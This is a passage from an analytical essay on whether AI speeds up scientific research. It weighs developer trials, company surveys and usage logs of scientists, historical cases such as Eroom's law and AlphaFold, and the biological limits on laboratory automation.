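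As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is the opposite of what the METR trial would suggest. Perhaps users correct their impressions more after a failed experiment than after a slow afternoon of programming. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Aidan Toner-Rodgers's widely cited 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* claimed to measure AI's effect on materials research in a laboratory, but it does not count as evidence. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* now lists the paper.

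### Longer periods, reorganised work and newer models

Most of these experiments stop when a task ends or after a few months, but AI can change how well people do later tasks. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who used AI for explanations instead of handing the work over. People who understand their code less well may take longer to find a fault in it months later, and a trial that times only the original task would leave out that extra time. Practice could also make people better at using AI. The 2025 METR trial found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is too short a period to show much about the effect of a year's practice.

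Trials that fix the tasks in advance also don't measure changes in what people choose to do. METR distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they do with it, and the gain in value. Suppose a researcher finishes a usual 40-hour week of work in 32 hours with AI and spends the other eight hours building eight data dashboards, each of which takes one hour with AI and ten without.

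| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the old tasks | 40 ÷ 32 | 1.25 |
| Speedup on the new mix of tasks | (40 + 80) ÷ 40 | 3 |
| Value, if each dashboard is worth two hours of ordinary work | (40 + 16) ÷ 40 | 1.4 |

METR suspects that the tasks in its developer trials lay somewhere between the mix developers worked on before AI and the mix they work on with it, so the results don't cleanly measure the speedup on either. Because the trials randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, they also can't measure the effect of reorganising a whole team around AI, for example by moving programmers into review.

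Models change faster than researchers can run and publish trials. METR's newest design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training program. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

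This large difference between two models on one research task suggests that results from 2025 are already out of date. However, the task was self-contained, like the HTTP server, and the pilot did not measure speedup over unaided work. Multiplying its 1.8 by the gains in earlier trials would mix different people, tasks and measures. Measuring that speedup directly is also becoming more expensive, because as AI improves, METR has to pay for more extra hours when people do the same tasks by hand.

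## Surveys and usage logs of working scientists

AI companies' records of what scientists ask for in an ordinary week also provide evidence from outside of trials. In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study that combined usage records with a survey of scientists. All three companies sell the products they studied.

### Whom the studies covered

Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, started with about 15 million anonymised interactions of all kinds with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. They then used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to discard non-work and educational use, keep occupations in which research is common, and pick out the scientific work. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, also catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models, AI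 systems built for one scientific purpose, such as predicting protein structures.

The third part of the study surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half said they used AI every day, but Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives researchers free access. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the study covered 580,186 scientific messages sent between 20 August and 22 September and a survey of 251 participants. The survey participants had applied for the programme and then volunteered to answer questions about AI, so they are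 probably keener on it than most scientists. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor. OpenAI published its summary of the findings on the same day that it announced, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, free access for up to 200,000 researchers.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. One of its lead authors is Jones, whose model of linked research tasks appeared earlier. Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, reports 128,914 sessions in the general Claude apps and 78,135 in Claude Code, all from August and September 2026. The company also surveyed 528 researchers. The session sample includes only individual subscriptions and excludes automated calls from other software, so it would miss a university laboratory with an institutional account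 or a laboratory that had built Claude into its own analysis pipeline.

OpenAI and Anthropic used classifiers to label the conversations instead of having researchers read them. This protected unpublished work but made mistakes harder to catch. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 invented transcripts, 83% of the field labels and 69% of the task labels were correct. Task accuracy was 64% when the transcript didn't contain the wording of the label. Real conversations may be harder to label than invented ones, but the main patterns hardly changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions labelled with high confidence.

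### What scientists use AI for

The most common use of AI differs across the three studies. The Gemini figures below come from *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026).

| Study | What the shares are shares of | Two reported uses |
|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues | Gemini interactions | Data analysis and modelling 42%, research communication 14% |
| Liao and colleagues | The average scientist's messages | Reading and learning 27.7%, writing and communication 26.9% |
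| Anthropic, Claude apps | Sessions | Data analysis 33.7%, writing and communication 32.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Sessions | Data analysis 48.1%, writing and communication 17.6% |

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers averaged. Suppose one scientist sends 90 messages about data analysis and another sends 10 about reading. Data analysis makes up 90% of all their messages, but the average of the two scientists' shares is 50%. OpenAI's figures average each user's shares in this second way, so heavy users count no more than light ones. The products also differ, and people who choose a coding agent such as Claude Code are likely to have data to analyse. Each company also drew up its own list of research activities, so a request to explain a statistical method could count as reading on one list and as data analysis on another.

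The evidence is more consistent about work for which scientists rarely use AI. Anthropic compared its sessions with SciNet's estimates of how researchers divide their research time. SciNet is a dataset of 7,262 research tasks, built largely with language models. Gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of sessions, and the gap is widest for data that must be collected physically, such as clinical or biochemical measurements. Writing takes 16% of research time and accounts for twice that share of sessions in the Claude apps.

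A language model also rated how well AI could do each task. The fifth of tasks rated highest had two to four times as much Claude use as their share of research time would predict, while scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest fifth, which includes most physical work. Researchers in Anthropic's survey said generating ideas and gathering data mattered most for their results, yet each made up a small share of Claude use. This matters for Amdahl's argument because AI is speeding up the steps it can do, which aren't necessarily the ones holding a project back.

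A low share of sessions is weak evidence that AI contributes little to a step, though. One short conversation might change the direction of a two-year project, while fixing a paper's wording could take 50 requests. In an earlier sample of ChatGPT requests, from June and July 2026, only 7% were about developing ideas. But Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the OpenAI study, reports that 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages about research ideas. In about 36% of such messages they asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had, and in about 23% they asked it to propose research questions. Requests for research from start to finish without human involvement made up 0.4% of messages.

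Usage records also greatly overrepresent computational fields. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounts for 11.9% of sessions in the Claude apps and 32.7% in Claude Code. An average over sessions therefore describes fields with little laboratory work much better than chemistry or medicine.

### Seven hours a week

The scientists in Google's survey said AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average. Someone who used to work 40 hours and now does the same work in 33 has a speedup of 40/33, or 1.21. For a 50-hour week, the same saving gives a speedup of 1.16.

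The table shows some combinations of the share of work accelerated and the task speedup that can produce this saving in the 40-hour week, with the maximum speedup Amdahl's formula allows for each.

| Task speedup | Hours a week these tasks took before AI | Accelerated share | Speedup now | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 21 | 53% | 1.21 | 2.1 |
| 2 times | 14 | 35% | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 10.5 | 26% | 1.21 | 1.4 |
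| 10 times | 7.8 | 19% | 1.21 | 1.2 |

If AI already does a few tasks ten times faster, better tools for those tasks can save almost no additional time, but there is still a lot to gain if it does half of the week's work 1.5 times faster.

Respondents to OpenAI's survey estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, which gives a rough idea of the task speedup. Xu (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports that the estimate was nearly 3 for research coding and 2 for developing ideas. Combining the 1.9 with Google's seven hours gives an accelerated share of 37% and a ceiling of about 1.6 on the overall speedup, though this mixes two groups of people and assumes that both judged their savings correctly. The 1.9 is also an average over eight kinds of research work as people do it now, and the speedup on the mix of tasks they did before AI may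 be smaller.

SciNet gives a reason to doubt the seven hours, or at least that they all came from research. It puts teaching, reviewing and other non-research work at 63.4% of researchers' time, which leaves 14.6 hours for research in a 40-hour week. Saving seven of those would mean almost halving the time scientists spend on research, including in fields where much of it happens at a laboratory bench. Perhaps the people in Google's survey do more research than average, or AI also helps them with teaching and administration. They may also have overestimated the time they saved. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom Xu quotes on the OpenAI survey, thinks that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

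### Checking the output

Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking what it produces, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the weekly saving of seven hours doesn't already account for checking, spending a quarter of it on checks reduces the saving to 5.25 hours and the speedup in a 40-hour week from 1.21 to 1.15.

Checking AI output takes more work in some fields than in others. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out whether it has the predicted function. Codreanu said in an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that health and life scientists spent the largest share of their saved time on validation. Gamble adds that in physical fields, checking a model's output can mean doing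 the experiment itself. The survey may record such an experiment both as time spent checking AI and as a later bottleneck, so subtracting both from the gain would count the same delay twice.

About 45% of OpenAI's respondents said that having to check or correct answers limited ChatGPT's value to them. Google's similar figure of 46% came from a different question. A scientist could spend a third of the saved time on checks and still not regard them as a serious limit.

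A third measure, from OpenAI's message records, is the share of requests that led to a follow-up, meaning that the next scientific message in the conversation, within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The share was 31.8% for the average scientist. Within the same kind of task, requests that called for more scientific expertise had more follow-ups. The 31.8% is not an error rate, because some follow-ups only ask for clearer wording, and a scientist who finds a bug by running the code may fix it without telling ChatGPT. The figure also doesn't measure how long the checking took.

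### Reinvested time and the backlog of hypotheses

Google's respondents put most of the time they saved back into research. The 1.21 speedup doesn't count that extra work. If AI does the 14 hours of desk work in the 40-hour week twice as fast, the researcher gets seven hours back and can use them in several ways.

| What the researcher does with the seven hours | Work done, in hours without AI | Hours worked | Ratio |
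|---|---|---|---|
| Stops work early | 40 | 33 | 1.21 |
| More desk work with AI | 54 | 40 | 1.35 |
| More laboratory work by hand | 47 | 40 | 1.18 |

Desk work gives the highest ratio but may produce the fewest results. Suppose the original week included 14 hours at the bench, enough to test two hypotheses. With seven more bench hours, the researcher could test three, or 1.5 times as many, if the equipment is free and the experiments require more hands-on work than waiting. If the researcher spends those seven hours on reading and analysis instead, they still test only two hypotheses, and any new ideas have to wait to be tested.

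Many scientists report such a queue. In the Google survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Nearly a quarter said physical experiments, data collection or both now held them back, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern when the early steps of research speed up. But the survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI, and a laboratory that lost a technician or a grant would also fall behind on its experiments. OpenAI's respondents could choose up to three constraints on their work, and 52% chose a lack of time or staff, 44% a lack of money and 26% the difficulty of validating or reproducing results.

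A longer list of hypotheses can still be worth having. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month. It used to have ten new ideas a month, of which one would work. With AI it has 20, of which two would work. If it picks ten at random, it can expect one success a month, as before. If it can rank the ideas well enough to get both good ones into the top ten, it has two successes from the same number of experiments. In either case it would report a growing backlog, with ten more untested ideas each month.

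The Google study didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu suspects many are worth considering and is optimistic that AI could help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Those criteria can conflict, because an idea that is easy to test may add little to existing knowledge. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most thought it was making research agendas broader and more ambitious. Ranking mainly by feasibility could therefore produce more successful experiments but make each one less valuable.

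### Anthropic's scenarios by field

Anthropic went further than the other two companies and estimated how much AI could raise research output in different fields. It used SciNet for the time researchers spend on each task and step, and ratings of AI's ability to identify which of that work AI could take over. It then used an economic model of linked tasks to convert the result into research output. Anthropic presents the results as scenarios that depend on these assumptions, not as forecasts.

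In the first scenario, scientists make full use of what AI can do now. Xinzhiyuan's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) reports that AI would take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%. If nothing else changed, those shares would give speedups of 1.37 to 2.08 times under Amdahl's formula, with a median of 1.61. Anthropic's own results for two computational fields are near the top of that range, at 2.02 times current output in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science.

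The second scenario automates every step that isn't physical. Output in statistics and computer science then rises to as much as 15 or 16 times its current level. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

The formulas from earlier sections show why laboratory fields gain so much less. If AI did all the non-physical work instantly and at no cost, the physical work would still take as long as before under Amdahl's law. In Jones's model with θ = −1, the laboratory would also move the money it saved into physical work.

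| Physical share of the original work | Amdahl's ceiling | Jones's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 16 | 256 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

A field that is half physical could go two to four times faster, while one that is about 6% physical could go 16 times faster or more. The highest multiples are also the least reliable. If a field's physical share were 10% instead of 6.25%, Amdahl's ceiling would fall from 16 to 10, and a dataset built largely by language models could easily be wrong by that much. The same error of 3.75 percentage points in a field that is half physical would change the ceiling by less than a tenth.

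Even the low multiples may overestimate how much sooner laboratory projects end. SciNet records researchers' working time, which leaves out most of the weeks a biologist waits for cells to grow.

The scenarios also describe what AI could do if scientists used it wherever it is capable, which they don't yet do. They cover only research. If AI eliminated the research part of a 40-hour week, about 25 hours of teaching, reviewing and other duties would remain, based on SciNet's estimates.

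### Expected discoveries and actual ones

None of the three studies counted discoveries. OpenAI asked its respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 98% expected it to happen sooner with AI. About half expected it three to six years sooner, which would mean making the discovery in four to seven years, or 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast.

Those answers are hard to reconcile with a strong bottleneck. If every step toward the discovery went 1.9 times faster, as the same people estimated for their current research work, the discovery would take 5.3 years instead of 10. The 4.7 years saved is well within the range that half of them chose. They may expect AI to improve greatly over the decade, including at the steps it can't help with today, or they may have applied the speedup they notice in their desk work to the whole process.

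In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, free access to Claude Code led to more projects but no significant increase in papers. A usage log from those six months would have recorded the extra activity but not the number of papers.

Logs are no better at measuring quality. Anthropic reports that in the same trial, 39% of the researchers with free access used AI for robustness checks, compared with 28% of the control group. These checks test whether a result survives other reasonable choices of data or method. They take time and don't add to the number of papers, so they would look like wasted effort in a count of output, although they might prevent a false result from being published. Other researchers would have to reanalyse the papers from both groups to find out whether they did.

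## What happened when earlier tools sped up single research steps

Long before language models, scientists had tools that made one step of their work thousands or millions of times faster. If slow steps limit research as strongly as Amdahl's law implies, these tools should have sped up whole fields far less than they sped up that step. The history of these tools covers much longer periods than any trial of AI, but it is a better guide to AI that speeds up one step than to AI that takes over most of a project.

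### Computers in economics and particle physics

Economists use regression to estimate, for example, how wages vary with schooling. Jones writes that the matrix arithmetic for a single regression on a large dataset would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. If a working life is 80,000 hours, the computer is about 5 million times faster. Jones sees no comparable speedup in economists' progress in understanding the economy, and concludes that other steps hold them back.

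The example is weaker than the 5 million figure suggests. Before computers, economists chose problems small enough to calculate by hand rather than spend a lifetime on one regression, so the time they saved was much smaller. Arithmetic was also only one part of a project, so even a huge gain there could be hard to spot in the history of a field. Jones concedes in his 2026 talk that economics has no agreed measure of progress, and he relies on the impression that statistical software brought no sharp break.

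The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) discussed particle physics in a published comment on Jones's paper. According to Jones's summary of the comment, computing radically improved key tasks in the field, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Jones adds that new tools can create tasks for people. For instance, a detector that records more collisions needs more people to calibrate it and decide which collisions to keep.

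Particle physicists have also used machine learning for about four decades, according to AI4HEP, a British project on AI in the field. But theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists announced its discovery only in 2012, after building a collider powerful enough to look for it. Faster analysis could not have produced the collisions sooner.

Nobody could have sorted those collisions by hand, though, so computers were indispensable to the discovery even if the field's major results don't arrive more often than they used to. A tool's contribution depends on how the field would have done on its newer problems without it, so comparing the field's pace before and after the tool arrived doesn't measure that contribution.

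### Eroom's law

Drug discovery has better data. In a 2012 paper summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, spelled backwards. Halving every nine years for 60 years amounts to a hundredfold fall, and Scannell's later essay, the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, gives the same figure for 1950 to 2010, after adjusting for inflation.

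Over those 60 years, DNA sequencing, automated screening of chemicals, X-ray crystallography and computational chemistry came into wide use, became orders of magnitude cheaper, or both. The price of sequencing fell even faster than the price of computing. Regulators in the United States kept approving 20 to 30 drugs a year, but by the end companies were spending about a hundred times as much on each as at the start.

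Amdahl's law alone can't explain a decline like this. If one step gets faster and nothing else changes, the project can't become slower. A hundredfold fall means that other steps became far more expensive, or that many more projects failed.

In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth lists the four causes the 2012 paper proposed. New drugs had to beat an ever-improving stock of old ones. Regulators became more cautious after scandals such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Companies responded to problems by adding money and staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening raised the odds that a molecule would work in people.

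The first cause pushes research towards harder problems. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to about a tenth, but it works as well as before. These cheaper drugs, called generics, made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% now, according to the OECD essay. A new antidepressant has to compete with them, so companies have moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a long record of failure.

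The fourth cause is closer to a bottleneck. Laboratories screen drug candidates on cells or animals, and the resulting ranking is useful only if it resembles the one that tests in patients would give. Scannell calls this resemblance predictive validity. Lubroth cites Scannell's finding that raising the correlation between laboratory results and results in patients by about 0.1 can be worth as much as screening a hundred times as many candidates.

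A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the candidates' true effectiveness follows a bell curve and the laboratory picks the candidate with the best test result.

| Correlation between test and patients | Candidates screened | Expected effectiveness of the pick (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.75 |

The slightly better test on 100 candidates does almost as well as the poor test on 10,000. In this calculation, testing fewer candidates with a better test is a less favourable trade when the test is already good, but the tests for diseases such as Alzheimer's are poor. Scannell warns that training AI on data from bad disease models simply "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that first find a test that captures the right biology and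 then use AI to run it on a larger scale.

### Whether the decline has stopped

The fall ended around 2010, but no clear recovery has followed. Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have been roughly flat since then. In his OECD essay, he describes a modest rise, with annual approvals about doubling. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each has fewer eligible patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, also found that productivity had recently stabilised, at a cost of over $3.5 billion per novel drug.

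Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 79 new active substances reached patients worldwide in 2025. Success rates held steady and programmes that use AI showed an early sign of a benefit, but development times lengthened to match the longest of the past decade.

The average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch also rose, from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025, across 20 large companies covered in *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, a report by the consultancy Deloitte. A single year's figure is noisy, because it also goes up when fewer drugs happen to be in late-stage development. The companies' expected return on late-stage drugs improved to 7.0%, but it would have been 2.9% without the GLP-1 class of obesity and diabetes drugs. Deloitte finds that AI has not yet cut time and cost at scale, and blames companies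 for introducing it one function at a time.

Companies have started more projects. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then dipped to 22,940 in 2026, partly because the firm that counts them changed its method. The pipeline nearly quadrupled while approvals roughly doubled. Faster early steps feeding a slow later one would produce this pattern, but so would a move to diseases where more drugs fail. Many of the drugs now in development also haven't had time to reach approval.

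### AlphaFold, from structures to drugs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind (2025) estimates that finding its more than 200 million predicted structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years, but nobody would have done most of that work. Experimenters have solved about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s.

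*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examined what happened after the first public release of predictions in July 2021. For the later stages, it compared proteins that had no experimental structure before the release with proteins that already had one and so gained little from a prediction.

| Stage | What Hill and Stein measured | Change after the release |
|---|---|---|
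| Experimental structures | New entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive | Almost none |
| Basic research | Papers on previously unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones | Up 16% to 25%, and 35% to 40% by 2024 |
| Early drug research | Published tests of whether molecules act on those proteins, relative to solved ones | None detected |

By early 2024, more than 60% of new entries used data that researchers had collected after the release, so experimenters weren't just finishing old projects. One reason to continue experiments is that predictions can't fully replace them. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a drug attached. Specialists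 may also prefer to keep doing what they trained for.

AlphaFold sped up one step of x-ray crystallography. In this method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire x-rays at it and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. The last step is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers took this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often when nobody had solved a similar protein. Once they could use predictions as starting points, the gap fell below 10 points. Yet the number of finished structures hardly changed, as one would expect if growing crystals or winning grants limited the pace. Researchers may also have used the easier method to take on harder proteins, which would not show up in a count of structures.

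A 2025 study by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson seems to contradict this. According to seongokryu, in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the study found that AlphaFold users deposited 45% to 49% more experimental structures than similar researchers who didn't use it. Both results can be right if the users are a minority. If they used to supply 10% of all structures, a 47% increase in their output would raise the total by less than 5%. They may also have been more productive to begin with, even though the study compared them with similar researchers. Their output of papers rose much less, by 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories.

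The growth in papers about previously unsolved proteins is the best evidence that AlphaFold removed an obstacle. For example, one group had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. They knew that a protein on the egg was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure of an obscure sperm protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that it formed a complex with two other proteins, and their experiments then confirmed this.

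It is less clear that protein science as a whole sped up. Hill and Stein measured one group of proteins relative to another, so scientists may have written more papers or just switched topics. Before AlphaFold, solved proteins made up about 8% of all proteins but had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, depending on how papers are counted. Unsolved proteins therefore accounted for very roughly half of all papers. A 20% rise in papers on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones would mean about 10% more papers overall if work on solved proteins held steady, but no overall rise if scientists only switched topics.

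Nothing similar has yet appeared in drug research, though the estimates are imprecise and the data leave out tests that companies never publish. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited by clinical research, but a citation does not mean that a treatment has followed. It is too soon to expect approved drugs.

Hill and Stein think a protein's structure probably isn't enough to start a drug project. Companies first want to know what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Hill and Stein doubt that experimenters had already solved the structures of most proteins that matter for medicine, because an American research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those.

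### Bottlenecks, harder problems or poor measures

Slow progress after a fast new tool can result from a bottleneck, but it can also have other causes. Suppose better tools made drug research ten times as productive while the remaining diseases became 1,000 times harder to treat. Drugs per dollar would still fall a hundredfold, and the tools would look useless. Economists call this "fishing out" because researchers catch the easy ideas first. The outcome measure may also be misleading. A count of approvals treats a Covid vaccine the same as a drug that barely improves on an old one, and an approval in the 1960s the same as one today, although the required evidence has changed.

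Repeating old work with new tools would help separate the first two explanations. A laboratory could take a protein structure first solved in the 1990s, hide the known answer, and time the whole project. If the laboratory finished far sooner than the original team, the speedup would be real, and the harder problems researchers now work on would be hiding it. If growing crystals and waiting for equipment took as long as they did then, those steps would be a real bottleneck. Nobody can rerun a whole drug programme, but researchers could compare costs over time within a disease whose difficulty has changed little.

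A more direct test for a bottleneck is to relieve the suspected slow step and see whether output rises. Funders could randomly give some laboratories more capacity for animal or cell experiments and others more computing, then count validated results. Drug research has produced two rough natural experiments of this kind. Genetic methods have produced better disease models for some rare conditions, and according to the OECD essay, these models account for much of the rise in approvals since 2010. A drug against an essential HIV protein won approval in 1995, six years after researchers published the protein's structure, because regulators shortened a process that usually takes 10 to 15 years. Both cases suggest that the later steps had been holding research back. But rare genetic diseases may also be easier problems, and the AIDS epidemic brought unusual urgency.

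The measures need to be checked against outcomes that reflect value, such as healthy years of life gained. If drugs per dollar stayed flat while healthy years gained per dollar rose, the apparent stagnation would come from counting drugs instead of their benefits. According to the OECD essay, healthy years are the more appealing measure, but nobody can calculate them with much precision, partly because doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a new drug.

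The regression example can't yet show which of these explanations is right, and Eroom's law almost certainly involves harder problems as well as bottlenecks. AlphaFold allows the cleanest comparison because it added far more information about some proteins than others at the same time. But the proteins with previously unsolved structures may have attracted little research because they matter less. Papers linking them to disease have increased markedly since about 2023. If tests of drugs that target these proteins increase a few years later, missing biological knowledge was probably the bottleneck. If the tests don't increase, even for proteins whose role in disease is well understood by then, many of these proteins were probably always poor drug targets.

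## Laboratory experiments and how far automation shortens them

Finding out what a protein does usually requires experiments on living cells. The time spent on such an experiment has six parts: ordering materials and setting up equipment, working by hand, waiting for cells to grow or chemicals to react, queueing for instruments, analysing the data, and repeating whatever failed. AI and robots shorten some of these much more than others.

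### Where the time goes

Almost every project in molecular biology involves cloning DNA, which takes up to a week according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. Researchers copy a stretch of DNA, insert it into a loop of DNA and put the loop into living cells, and each step takes several hours to a day. A robot can do the pipetting overnight, but the cells still need time to grow. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes about 20 doublings, which is less than seven hours for *E. coli* and about 20 days for human cells.

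Chemists have more control over their waiting times. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues describe an automated platform that sintered powder, heating it until it fused, in ten minutes instead of two to six hours. In another case, a robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

Logistics can take longer than the science. One AI-guided protein engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12 months. The team thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Shared facilities such as Carnegie Mellon's robotic laboratory, which has more than 80 major instruments according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), may help with queues, but they can also develop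 queues of their own.

Analysis is the easiest part to speed up. An AI agent took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples. Two specialist facilities quote 10 to 12 hours for the same job.

Repeats are much harder to predict. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. A robot would have had to notice an oily film on the liquid without being told to look for it.

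### A floor set by living cells

Suppose a group edits a gene in a single cell, grows a million descendants and measures the effect. The growth times below follow from the division rates above, and the other durations are invented. In this example, automation makes every step except growth ten times faster.

| Part | Human cells, by hand (days) | Human cells, automated (days) | *E. coli*, by hand (days) | *E. coli*, automated (days) |
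|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering and setup | 8 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Hands-on work | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Growth | 20 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Instrument queue | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Analysis | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 20.3 | 2.3 |

The same robots speed up the bacterial experiment by a factor of about nine, but the human one by a factor of only 1.8. Even if the robots worked instantly, the human experiment would still take at least 20 days.

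Each repeat adds another 20 days of cell growth. If half of all attempts fail, the group needs two attempts on average, or 80 days by hand. Automation alone reduces this to 44 days, without shortening the wait for cells to grow. If software also catches enough mistakes beforehand to raise the success rate to 80%, the group repeats the growth period less often, and the average falls to 27.5 days, a speedup of 2.9 over working by hand.

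The group could also redesign the experiment. If it edits 1,000 cells at once, growing them to a million takes only ten doublings, or ten days. But the cells will carry a mixture of edits, which may be good enough for a first look but not for a question that needs identical cells.

### What the 2025 biomedical estimates assume

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate the speedup for a whole biomedical project. They divided research into eight cognitive tasks and one physical task, running experiments. They searched the literature up to March 2025 and found 20 speedup figures in 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or above a much higher threshold, which was 10 for physical tasks and 50 for cognitive ones.

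They took a twofold speedup of both kinds of work as what current AI could deliver. For a future in which AI does expert-level research with little supervision and also controls the robots, they chose 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. Their formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with biological waiting as the part that stays fixed:

research time = (time that can shrink ÷ speedup) + biological time

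Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, three of which are biological waiting. Current AI would cut the project to 19.5 months, a 1.8-fold speedup. The future AI would cut it to 3.6 months, a 10-fold speedup, and biological waiting would then take up 83% of the time.

The tenfold result depends heavily on the three-month assumption. It also depends on classing ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks that AI could do 100 times faster, even though much of the time they take is spent waiting for other people. Changing either assumption in the formula gives a much lower figure.

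| Time that nothing can shorten | Project length with the future AI (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months of biology | 3.6 | 10 |
| 9 months of biology | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| 3 months of biology and 6 of approvals and review | 9.5 | 3.8 |

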